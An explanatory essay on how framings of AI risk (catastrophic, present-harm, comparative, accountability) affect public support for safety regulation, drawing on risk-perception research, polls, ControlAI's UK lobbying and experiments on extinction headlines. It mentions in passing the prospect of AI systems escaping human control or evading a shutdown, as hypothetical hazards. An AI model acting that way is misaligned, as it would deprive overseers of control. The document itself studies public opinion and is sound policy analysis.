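# Which public framings of AI risk build durable support for safety regulation

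## What a framing is, and what counts as durable support

Safety regulation for AI means binding rules on the developers of the most capable systems, such as testing before release, incident reporting and a guaranteed means of shutdown. Most Americans favour such rules when polled. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Far fewer people treat the matter as urgent. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote and 85% named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, the share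 who mentioned computers or technology rounded to zero.

Binding rules have come slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models wanted a slowdown so regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one because he feared China would gain an advantage. The photograph with their story shows "a small group of people" holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

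Many campaigners think the way they present the risk could help turn this wide, quiet agreement into pressure, but they disagree about which presentation would work.

### Framing

A framing is a way of presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out and shapes how people judge the issue. In an influential 1993 definition, the political communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting parts of a perceived reality and making them prominent in a text, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research from several disciplines, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede that the field has no single good definition. Some researchers use "frame" for a structure of knowledge, such as what everyone knows about how a child's birthday party goes. Others use it for a feature of a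 message, which is the sense that matters to campaigners. Evidence is needed to show whether an audience adopts the frame a message offers.

Equivalency framing describes the same facts in different words. In a classic experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. When people were told that the safe programme would save 200, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they were told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome, 78% chose the gamble. People also call ground beef less greasy and better tasting when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat", even if they have just tasted it.

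Emphasis framing means presenting an issue in a way that makes some facts or considerations more prominent than others. In one experiment, students read a news report about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university. One version treated the rally as a test of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who read the free-speech version were more tolerant of the rally. The researchers traced the difference to how much weight readers gave each value, as the public-order version made public order seem more important.

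Nearly every public message about AI risk is an emphasis framing. Warnings about extinction and about lost jobs, for example, make different claims rather than restating one fact, and some of those claims may be new to the audience. An experiment that compares the two warnings therefore cannot by itself show how much of the difference in their effects comes from wording and how much from new information. A campaigner choosing between messages may not need to know, but the distinction matters for predicting whether an effect will last. An advantage that comes from an unfamiliar fact should shrink as the fact becomes common knowledge, while one that comes from emphasis need not.

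Even the textbook examples of equivalency framing are less equivalent than they look. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe programme sound better than when it is described as one in which 400 people will die. When he added "exactly", the effect disappeared, although other researchers have found conflicting evidence. Flusberg and colleagues conclude that framing effects are largely a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. If that is right, searching for wording about AI that persuades people regardless of the information it conveys is probably a waste of time, and campaigners should ask what their audience learns or infers from each message.

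### One rule in four versions

The four messages below frame the same proposal, which would require an independent body to test the most capable AI systems before their developers release them. The author wrote the messages as illustrations and did not quote them from a campaign or a study.

- Catastrophic framing, centred on mass death, loss of human control or extinction: "An AI system that slips out of human control could kill millions of people. No company should release its most powerful system until independent testers have checked that we can stop it."
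- Present-harm framing, centred on harm people can already see: "Chatbots have already given dangerous advice to children. Independent testers should check the most powerful systems before they reach anyone else's child."
- Comparative framing, which likens AI to something already regulated: "A new drug has to pass trials before a pharmacy can sell it. The most powerful AI systems should have to pass independent tests before release too."
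- Accountability framing, about who caused a harm and who should answer for it: "A few companies decide for themselves when a powerful AI system is safe to release, and other people pay for their mistakes. Independent testers should check their work first."

The comparative version relies on what people know about drug approval, including that a regulator can refuse it, and contains no claim that AI has hurt anyone. Flusberg and colleagues call this mechanism schematic structuring, and a study of crime reports demonstrates it. People who read a report describing crime as a "beast" ravaging a city proposed more enforcement, such as building jails, than people whose report described it as a "virus". Asking people for a synonym of "beast" before they read a neutral report had no such effect, so the word alone is not enough and the comparison has to organise how people understand the problem.

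Audiences also draw conclusions about the speaker. In another experiment in the review, conservatives were less likely to oppose an environmental policy when its wording appealed to a need for closure, a trait more common among conservatives, because they assumed a fellow conservative had proposed it. Listeners may likewise infer a speaker's political side from a present-harm message about AI and the environment.

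A message can also have both a wanted and an unwanted effect. War metaphors raise people's sense of urgency, which is usually why speakers choose them. But people who read about a cancer patient's "battle" agreed more with fatalistic statements about the disease than people who read about his "journey". Cancer is very different from AI regulation, so the result may not carry over, but it is still a good reason to judge a framing on more than one outcome.

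### Five things a framing can change

**Agreement** is support for the rule itself, and most polls measure this. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) separates what people think about AI from what they feel and do. In its database of studies from 2014 to 2023, the vast majority of survey questions were about what people think. Agreement also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning a local data center, using the same wording for the ban each time but changing the alternative. A majority backed the ban when the alternative was a data center under no AI-specific rules, but not when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards.

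**Salience** is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. For AI, the result depends heavily on how salience is measured. AP-NORC's respondents could apparently name several issues, since the shares for the top few add up to far more than 100%. Its figure therefore shows that about a third of adults list AI, but gives little indication of how high they rank it. Gallup sets a harder test, because respondents must think of the problem unprompted. However, its list has no separate category for AI, so someone who fears losing a job to AI may well be counted under unemployment.

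**Mobilisation** is the step from holding an opinion to acting on it, for example by signing a petition or changing a vote. Many studies measure only what people say they intend to do. People do not always follow through, so a rise in intentions is weaker evidence than a rise in signatures.

**Polarization** is a widening gap between political parties or groups. An existing gap does not show that a message caused it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. This suggests that the issues a message emphasizes could affect polarization, but only an experiment can show whether they do. Averages can hide polarization, because a message that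 gains ten points among Democrats and loses ten among Republicans can appear to have no effect. Framings can also narrow a gap. In one set of studies, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the message presented gay couples as patriotic Americans, and liberals became more supportive of military spending when the message presented the military as a route out of poverty.

**Backlash** occurs when a message moves opinion away from its goal or reduces trust in its sender. Whether this happens may depend on who is speaking. In a 1990 experiment, Hamilton and colleagues found that intense language made a credible source more persuasive and a source with low credibility less so. Alarming language about AI could likewise help some messengers and hurt others.

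### What makes support durable

Support is durable if it persists over time, survives opposing arguments and outlasts changes of government. A framing could build support that meets only one of these criteria, and each criterion needs its own kind of evidence.

To test whether an effect persists, researchers have to ask the same people again weeks or months later, without repeating the message. Most of the effects above were measured minutes after people read the message.

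Opponents usually respond with counter-framing, a message that stresses another aspect of the issue, such as the claim that rules would let China take the lead. The AI Policy Institute included counterarguments in its main poll questions, and majorities still chose safety standards. This was a mild test because respondents encountered both sides only once, together, and in the pollster's words. In a real campaign, people hear the opposing case many times, often from politicians they already trust.

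No survey experiment can show that support outlasts a change of government. That evidence has to come from the history of other regulated technologies, and from whether voters of both parties support regulation before the government changes. A rule may survive a new government because voters would punish its repeal, or merely because repeal is slow and difficult. Only the first reason is evidence of durable public support.

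For regulation to last, some of the salience or mobilisation probably has to last along with public agreement. People can agree with a proposal for decades without any politician losing a seat over it.

### How an experiment isolates the effect of a framing

An ordinary poll cannot show that a framing changed anyone's mind. People who have heard warnings of catastrophe and support regulation may have sought out the warnings because they were already worried. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to framings at random.

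Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. One group reads the catastrophic message. The other, the control group, reads something unrelated, such as a paragraph about gardening. Everyone then rates their support for testing before release from 1 to 7, and this rating is the outcome measure. The researcher subtracts the control group's average from the other group's average. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average in party, age, prior worry and everything else, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the message.

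Studies of natural speech lack this protection. In a study of nearly 200 emergency calls in Perth, Australia, callers answered in about 9 seconds when operators said "tell me what's happened" and in about 18 when they used the scripted "tell me exactly what happened". But the operators chose their own words, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of call.

Even a randomized experiment can produce a result that later studies fail to reproduce. On the eve of the 2008 US presidential election, researchers gave registered Californian voters a short survey that asked either about being "a voter" or about going "to vote". According to voting records, turnout was 95.5% in the "voter" group and 81.8% in the other, a very large difference for such a small change in wording. A similar result followed in New Jersey. Other researchers then failed to reproduce the effect on turnout in papers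 from 2016, 2018 and 2023. Flusberg and colleagues note that exact replication in the field is difficult, so the original result may still hold under some conditions, but it is too uncertain to plan a campaign around.

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. The calculation is simple:

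effect = (average in the message group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If the control group averages 4.8 on the 7-point scale and the message group averages 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it. On a yes-or-no question, the same effect is about 10 percentage points when half the public already agrees and about 8 points when 80% does.

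An experiment with a control group shows whether a framing works better than no message. Campaigners usually want to know whether it works better than another framing, and that difference tends to be much smaller. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish two messages with true effects of 0.20 and 0.15. Reducing the margin to 0.03 takes about 8,500 people per group.

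## How people judge technological risks, and how they judge AI

Campaigners cannot test every message on thousands of people, so they need some way to predict which ones will work. One basis for such predictions is the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities and then identify the few dimensions underlying the ratings. Studies have repeatedly found two dimensions, dread and unknown risk, and people tend to want the strictest regulation for the hazards they dread most.

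### From thirty hazards to two dimensions

The method grew out of doubts about an earlier one. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used data on the risks and benefits of different activities to infer how much risk people accept, assuming that society had found roughly the right balance for each activity by trial and error. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein write in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that concerns about Starr's assumptions led them and their colleagues to ask people directly.

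Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the resulting study in 1978. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and members' husbands, and they judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with nearly the same wording. Participants had three tasks:

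1. Put the 30 hazards in order of risk, give the least risky a 10 and scale the others to match, so that 200 means twenty times as risky. (Some participants did this for benefits instead.)
2. Decide whether each hazard's present risk is acceptable, too high or lower than it needs to be, and by what factor it should change.
3. Rate each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily; whether death comes at once or later; whether the people exposed understand the risk; whether scientists do; whether personal skill can prevent death or serious injury; whether the risk is new; whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers; whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread; and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

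Averaging the answers to the third task gives a table with 30 rows, one per hazard, and nine columns, one per quality. Many of the columns rise and fall together. People who think a hazard voluntary, for example, also tend to think it controllable and well known. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine columns with fewer. In *Rating the Risks*, an early account from the same team, the researchers began with a weighted sum of the ratings:

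score of a hazard = (w₁ × rating on quality 1) + (w₂ × rating on quality 2) + … + (w₉ × rating on quality 9)

The researchers kept the overall size of the weights fixed and chose the weights that spread the hazards' scores as widely as possible. They then built a second score, uncorrelated with the first, that captured as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, they rotated the pair, shifting weight between the two scores until each quality counted mainly towards one of them. Rotation makes the scores easier to interpret without changing how much variation they explain together. The names "dread" and "unknown risk" are the researchers' interpretation of the qualities that ended up together.

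Under the definitions that became standard around the time of Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987), dread combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatality, unfair distribution and the gut feeling of dread itself. Unknown risk combines novelty, invisibility, delayed effects and scientific uncertainty. Researchers added fairness and visibility to the original nine qualities in later studies.

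When Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 83 US residents about the 30 hazards in 2013, the ranking by risk had barely changed and the same two dimensions explained it. Nuclear power, which the League members had considered the riskiest, came second to handguns. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and involuntary exposure and lack of control contributed more to dread. Both samples were small, but two very different groups produced the pattern 35 years apart, which makes it hard to dismiss. It also suggests that people can still see a technology as high-risk after decades of experience with it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants durable support for regulation, although perceiving a risk is not the same as supporting rules.

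### Dread and the wish for regulation

When laypeople call a technology risky, they mean more than that it kills many people. *Rating the Risks* compared risk ratings for 25 hazards with the best technical estimates of annual deaths. Experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the paper concluded experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's ratings were only moderately related to the estimates. Ignorance of the death tolls doesn't seem to be the main reason, because laypeople asked for annual deaths give figures somewhat similar to the technical estimates.

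Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable end of all nine scales. Much of its perceived risk came from what people thought could happen in a bad year. When asked to imagine such a year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. So people can judge a technology extremely risky without believing it kills many people in a normal year. This matters for framing AI as a catastrophic risk, because that framing concerns deaths on a scale AI has never caused.

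Slovic and colleagues could predict laypeople's attitudes to regulating a hazard quite well from its position on the two dimensions, especially dread. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Experts' views were much less closely related to either dimension.

Laypeople thought the current risk of most activities was too high. If people want more safety almost everywhere, the large majority for AI safety rules partly reflects that general preference, not just concern about AI. This may help explain why so many Americans agree with safety regulation for AI while so few name AI as the country's most important problem.

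### What an accident foretells

Death tolls are also a poor guide to how people react to accidents. Analysts had proposed measuring the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N^α, with α greater than 1 because they considered one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. If α is 2, an accident that kills ten people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. But the formula gives zero for an accident that kills nobody, whatever α is. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths and was expected to cause few if any later ones, yet it greatly affected the structure and viability of the nuclear industry.

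Slovic and colleagues suggested that the formula leaves out an accident's signal value, meaning what people take the accident to foretell about future trouble. A train crash can kill dozens without teaching passengers anything new about trains, because they already know roughly how trains go wrong. But a minor fault in an unfamiliar technology may convince people that its operators do not understand it. For the same reason, an incident in which an AI system evaded its developers' controls could have high signal value even if nobody was hurt. Unknown risk may therefore have little effect on whether people want regulation in ordinary times, but a large effect on how they react when something goes wrong. How far that reaction spreads depends on media and institutions, which is the subject of research on the social amplification of risk.

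### Where AI falls

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) used the traditional scales to compare generative AI with six other digital hazards, including malware and phishing. The study surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. Generative AI scored 4.50 out of 7 on unknown risk, almost a full point above the next hazard. Its dread score was 4.39, fourth of the seven and a little above the midpoint of the scale. But workers rated its overall risk at 3.94, lower than every other hazard except internet browsing. Malware, phishing and both kinds of online theft scored above 6.

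These workers' ratings of generative AI's overall risk had almost no correlation with how unknown they thought it was (−0.05) and a moderate correlation with how much they dreaded it (0.47). If that holds elsewhere, a campaign that stresses how little anyone understands AI will achieve little unless it also gives people something to dread. But the workers were rating a fairly mild hazard. They had read a description of software that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would rate a system that had escaped human control.

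The study also covered too few hazards, only seven, to show whether dread and unknown risk are still the right dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, built a much larger dataset, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. The nine traditional qualities still worked well, together explaining about 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. The two-dimensional picture held up less well because one dimension dominated, with a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. Novelty and lack of knowledge, which should belong to the second dimension, were related to the first at least as strongly as to the second. A message that changes how familiar AI seems may therefore also change how much people dread it. Adding data on the words people associate with each risk raised the explained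 variation to 91%, so the nine qualities miss something, and the researchers' analysis suggests that part of it is emotional.

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, and what effects it might have, over the next decade. Each of 1,100 people in Germany rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), the same researchers put the statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. The averages, on a scale from −100 to +100, were as follows.

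| Rating | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public thus saw more risk and less benefit. Still, the two groups broadly agreed on which developments were likely (a correlation of 0.73) and which were good or bad (0.86). Some of the largest gaps in expectation were over the claims used in catastrophic framing. The experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. The researchers recruited experts partly through their own contacts, and about half of the experts described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, so the sample may not represent people who build frontier systems. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

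Brauner and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much perceived risk and perceived benefit each contributed to judgments of overall value when the other stayed the same. Among the public, risk had a weight of −0.36 and benefit had a weight of 0.70, so risk counted about half as much as benefit. Among experts, the weights were −0.20 and 0.62, so risk counted about a third as much. In a comparison of the 71 statements instead of people, risk counted for more, at roughly −0.5 against 0.7 for benefit.

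This could encourage opponents of regulation, because a message about AI's benefits may shift general opinion of AI more than an equally effective message about its risks. But neither survey measured support for safety regulation, which is different from general opinion of AI. A person can welcome AI that diagnoses disease and still want it tested first. The greater difficulty may be getting people to see both the benefits and the risks. In the German survey, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and Gabbiadini (2024) also found that people perceive AI's social risk and its social value as opposites.

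### What the theory implies for each framing

None of these studies tested a campaign message. To predict a message's effect from them, we have to assume that messages can change people's ratings and that dread causes the wish for regulation rather than merely accompanying it. If both assumptions are true, the four framings should work roughly as follows.

| Framing | Effect on dread | Effect on unknown risk | Effect on support for strict rules |
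|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Large rise, from mass death and loss of control | Some rise, because the danger is new and unseen | Rise |
| Present-harm | Small rise, mostly where victims had no choice | Fall, because the harm is visible and immediate | Small rise |
| Comparative | Fall, if AI seems more controllable | Fall, because AI seems more familiar | Fall, unless the comparison works in another way |
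| Accountability | Rise, from imposed risk and unfairness | Little change | Rise |

*Every entry is a prediction, not a finding.*

Campaigners who compare AI to medicines hope to increase support for testing, but according to the psychometric paradigm, making a hazard feel familiar and controllable should make people less keen to regulate it. However, the original scale for control asked whether "personal skill or diligence" could prevent death, and patients who trust a drug regulator do not think their own skill protects them. The comparison could therefore increase support by showing people a form of regulation they already know, with little effect on dread. If so, the psychometric paradigm is the wrong theory for explaining why it works.

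The hazard AI is compared to probably also affects how people judge it. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people how similar various hazards were to each other. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual qualities were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suspected that such resemblances shape reactions to new risks. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, for instance, people seemed to fear other over-the-counter medicines but not foods, which would have been just as easy to tamper with. Comparing AI to aircraft might therefore raise quite different fears from comparing it to nuclear weapons, even if both comparisons are used to call for testing.

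In the 1978 ratings, involuntary exposure belonged mainly to unknown risk. It now contributes more to dread, which gives accountability framing a firmer basis in the ratings. But this framing may not need dread. In 1982 Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas argued that disputes about technological risk are really about whether the institutions making decisions are legitimate and who receives the benefits and the hazards. Slovic and colleagues called this view "particularly cynical" and replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot settle every question. If Otway and Thomas were even partly right, telling people that a few companies decide for everyone would address their complaint, whether or not it frightened them.

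The prediction for the catastrophic framing is also incomplete, because the nine qualities describe how bad a mishap would be and barely cover how likely it is. A person could rate an AI catastrophe as uncontrollable, dreadful and certain to be fatal, and still regard it as science fiction. Campaigners who use this framing have to make the danger believable as well as terrible, and the dread score doesn't measure whether the audience believes it.

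Much of the effect of present-harm framing depends on signal value, meaning what people take an event to imply about future risks. A report that a chatbot gave one child dangerous advice describes a small, fairly understandable harm. It will probably alarm people far more if they conclude that developers cannot predict what their systems will do.

### Many hazards, many people

The classic studies asked people about many hazards and averaged their answers. Those averages can mislead a campaigner, who is concerned with one hazard and many people. For example, the public might dread nuclear power more than bicycles and want stricter rules for it, even if the individuals who dread nuclear power most want no stricter rules than their neighbours do. Slovic and colleagues recognised this problem and cited a study that found four types of people. One type saw some activities as both risky and highly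 beneficial, while another thought that beneficial activities were safe and risky ones were useless. A message that stresses both AI's dangers and its promise would presumably suit the first type better.

Carbone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between dread and perceived risk among individuals judging the same hazard. Workers who dreaded generative AI more than other workers did also tended to think it riskier, so the link is not just a product of averaging over people. The survey did not ask about regulation, so it does not show whether the link between dread and support for regulation also holds among individuals. The researchers also sorted the workers into four profiles, whose average dread of generative AI ran from 4.10 to 4.95. The difference is real but not huge, and the profiles overlapped heavily.

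It is harder to show that dread causes support for regulation. Someone may both dread AI and call for rules because they distrust technology companies. A frightening message could then raise that person's dread without changing their support for regulation. Slovic's *Perception of risk* presented the paradigm as a way to understand and anticipate public reactions, and a correlation can be enough for that. But a campaigner wants to change those reactions, and so needs to know whether dread causes support. Only a randomized experiment with a message that demonstrably raised dread could settle that question.

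Even if dread raises support, it may not lead people to act. In the Italian study, the workers with the most dread reported no more protective behaviour, such as checking where a link goes before clicking it, than those with the least. This is weak evidence about mobilisation, because checking links is a private habit and the calmer workers also rated themselves as somewhat more expert. Research on fear appeals deals more directly with when frightened people act.

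Finally, "AI" covers many hazards, and a single risk score averages over them. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, the average risk rating was +68 for AI that criminals misuse and +66 for AI that determines warfare, but −23 for AI that is humorous. The same scales can probably describe each AI hazard separately, since Slovic and colleagues split nuclear power into hazards such as waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents and found that the dimensions hardly changed. But the choice of framing largely determines which AI people have in mind, and that will affect where it falls on the scales and how much regulation they are predicted to want.

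People's reasons for disagreeing also vary from one hazard to another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. Disputes over extinction and jobs came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI's capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. Values and definitions played a larger part in disputes over AI and human relationships, such as whether comfort from an artificial companion counts as real connection.

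Podcast guests don't necessarily represent the public, but if ordinary sceptics reason as LeCun does, they already agree that extinction would be dreadful, so making it sound worse will not persuade them. They would need evidence that it could happen. But evidence about whether chatbots reduce loneliness may not persuade someone who thinks friendship with a chatbot is worthless even if it makes people feel better.

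## The view that the danger of catastrophe should be stated plainly

If dread makes people want strict rules, a message about mass death and loss of control should win support for regulation, provided people believe it. But campaigners who use catastrophic framing mostly defend it by saying that the danger is real and that people ought to hear about it, and they seldom appeal to psychology.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of US voters agreed with the statement in a poll for the AI Policy Institute two months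 later.

Other campaigners go further. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers in several countries, wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, warns that such a system could cause human extinction wherever it is built, and that nobody has a method to control one. The page also carries an endorsement from Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He writes of humanity's greatest threats, "None is more urgent than uncontrolled AI." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

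### The case against a softer message

One argument is that campaigners should say what they believe. In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people who work on AI policy to do this loudly and often. He thought that if speakers seem embarrassed to mention the danger, listeners will treat it as shameful to mention. Honesty also has a practical benefit, because opponents could expose a campaigner who talks in public about chatbots and children but mainly fears extinction.

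Another argument is that people need to see a danger large enough to justify the regulation they are asked to support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the institute's technical governance team, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities and keep current, safe applications available. A parent who is angry about what a chatbot told a child has little reason to want this treaty, because it might well leave the chatbot running while stopping work on systems that do not exist yet. Only someone who thinks those future systems could kill or disempower everyone is likely to accept the sacrifice.

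On this view, softer messages therefore lead to weaker rules. If voters demand protection for children, legislators will probably require age checks and crisis warnings, and may then feel they have dealt with AI.

This reasoning is convincing for a ban on superintelligence but less so for testing before release or incident reporting, because people who worry only about fraud or bad medical advice can also want independent testers. The reason behind a rule may still affect what it contains. A body created to check whether a chatbot gives children dangerous advice might never check whether the chatbot can evade a shutdown.

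### What ControlAI reports from Westminster

ControlAI has been stating the danger plainly to British politicians since late 2024. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez had briefed more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025, roughly a third each from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that people had told the group lawmakers would never support such strong wording, but one in three of those she met did so publicly.

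Support then grew quickly. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in several countries "without mincing words", and claims over 110 British supporters and two debates in the House of Lords. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 British signatories by May 2026 from more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so about one MP in fourteen had signed. More than ten MPs also support an amendment, on which ControlAI advised, that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

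These are real results for a small group that relied heavily on cold emails. They also show that the word "extinction" does not put off every lawmaker. It is harder to say how much the framing contributed. García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, since the listener will ask how and an unknown adviser lacks the standing to answer. She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement and lets them read the list of signatories. She also brings polls and press cuttings, and points out that bridges, drugs and aircraft must meet safety standards. A lawmaker who signs after a 45-minute pitch like this may have responded to the danger, the Nobel laureates on the list, the polls or García Martínez herself. ControlAI had no comparison group of lawmakers who heard a milder pitch.

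The statement the lawmakers signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", a much more moderate request than prohibition. When ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister in support. The government declined to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

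Two months later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used similar language, telling a Commons committee on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", after which it might improve itself in ways people could not control (Self 2026, *Burnham*). ControlAI had briefed his office, but he had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received a worried letter from the government's own AI Security Institute, and confirmed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Any of these could have influenced him. He asked for an international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, but not for a ban on superintelligence. So a prime minister has now warned of catastrophe, but the rules ControlAI wants have not yet followed.

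### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have long said that catastrophic framing does damage even when it persuades. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The House of Lords took a similar position before ControlAI began its briefings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but did not rule out catastrophe.

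Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such distraction happens in people's minds. In 2024 they ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in all, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

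Each participant read either five news headlines with their opening lines or no headlines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

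The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and the other measures from 1 to 10.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

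*An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would pass the usual test by luck even if the headlines did nothing.*

The headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in February it rose. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger June experiment found no such drop.

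People in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This fits the suspicion that catastrophic framing is less effective at convincing people a catastrophe could happen than at making them fear one.

The experiments have limits that matter for campaigns. People rated each risk separately, so they could express concern about one without giving up concern about another, whereas risks compete for space in a newspaper. The researchers measured reactions only once, to a single batch of headlines. They also asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, about support for AI governance, but the article reports no results for either. It therefore does not show whether extinction headlines make people want particular rules or act to get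 them.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risk does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for criticising AI hype, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong to think such discussion was a distraction, a view he had given up more than a year earlier.

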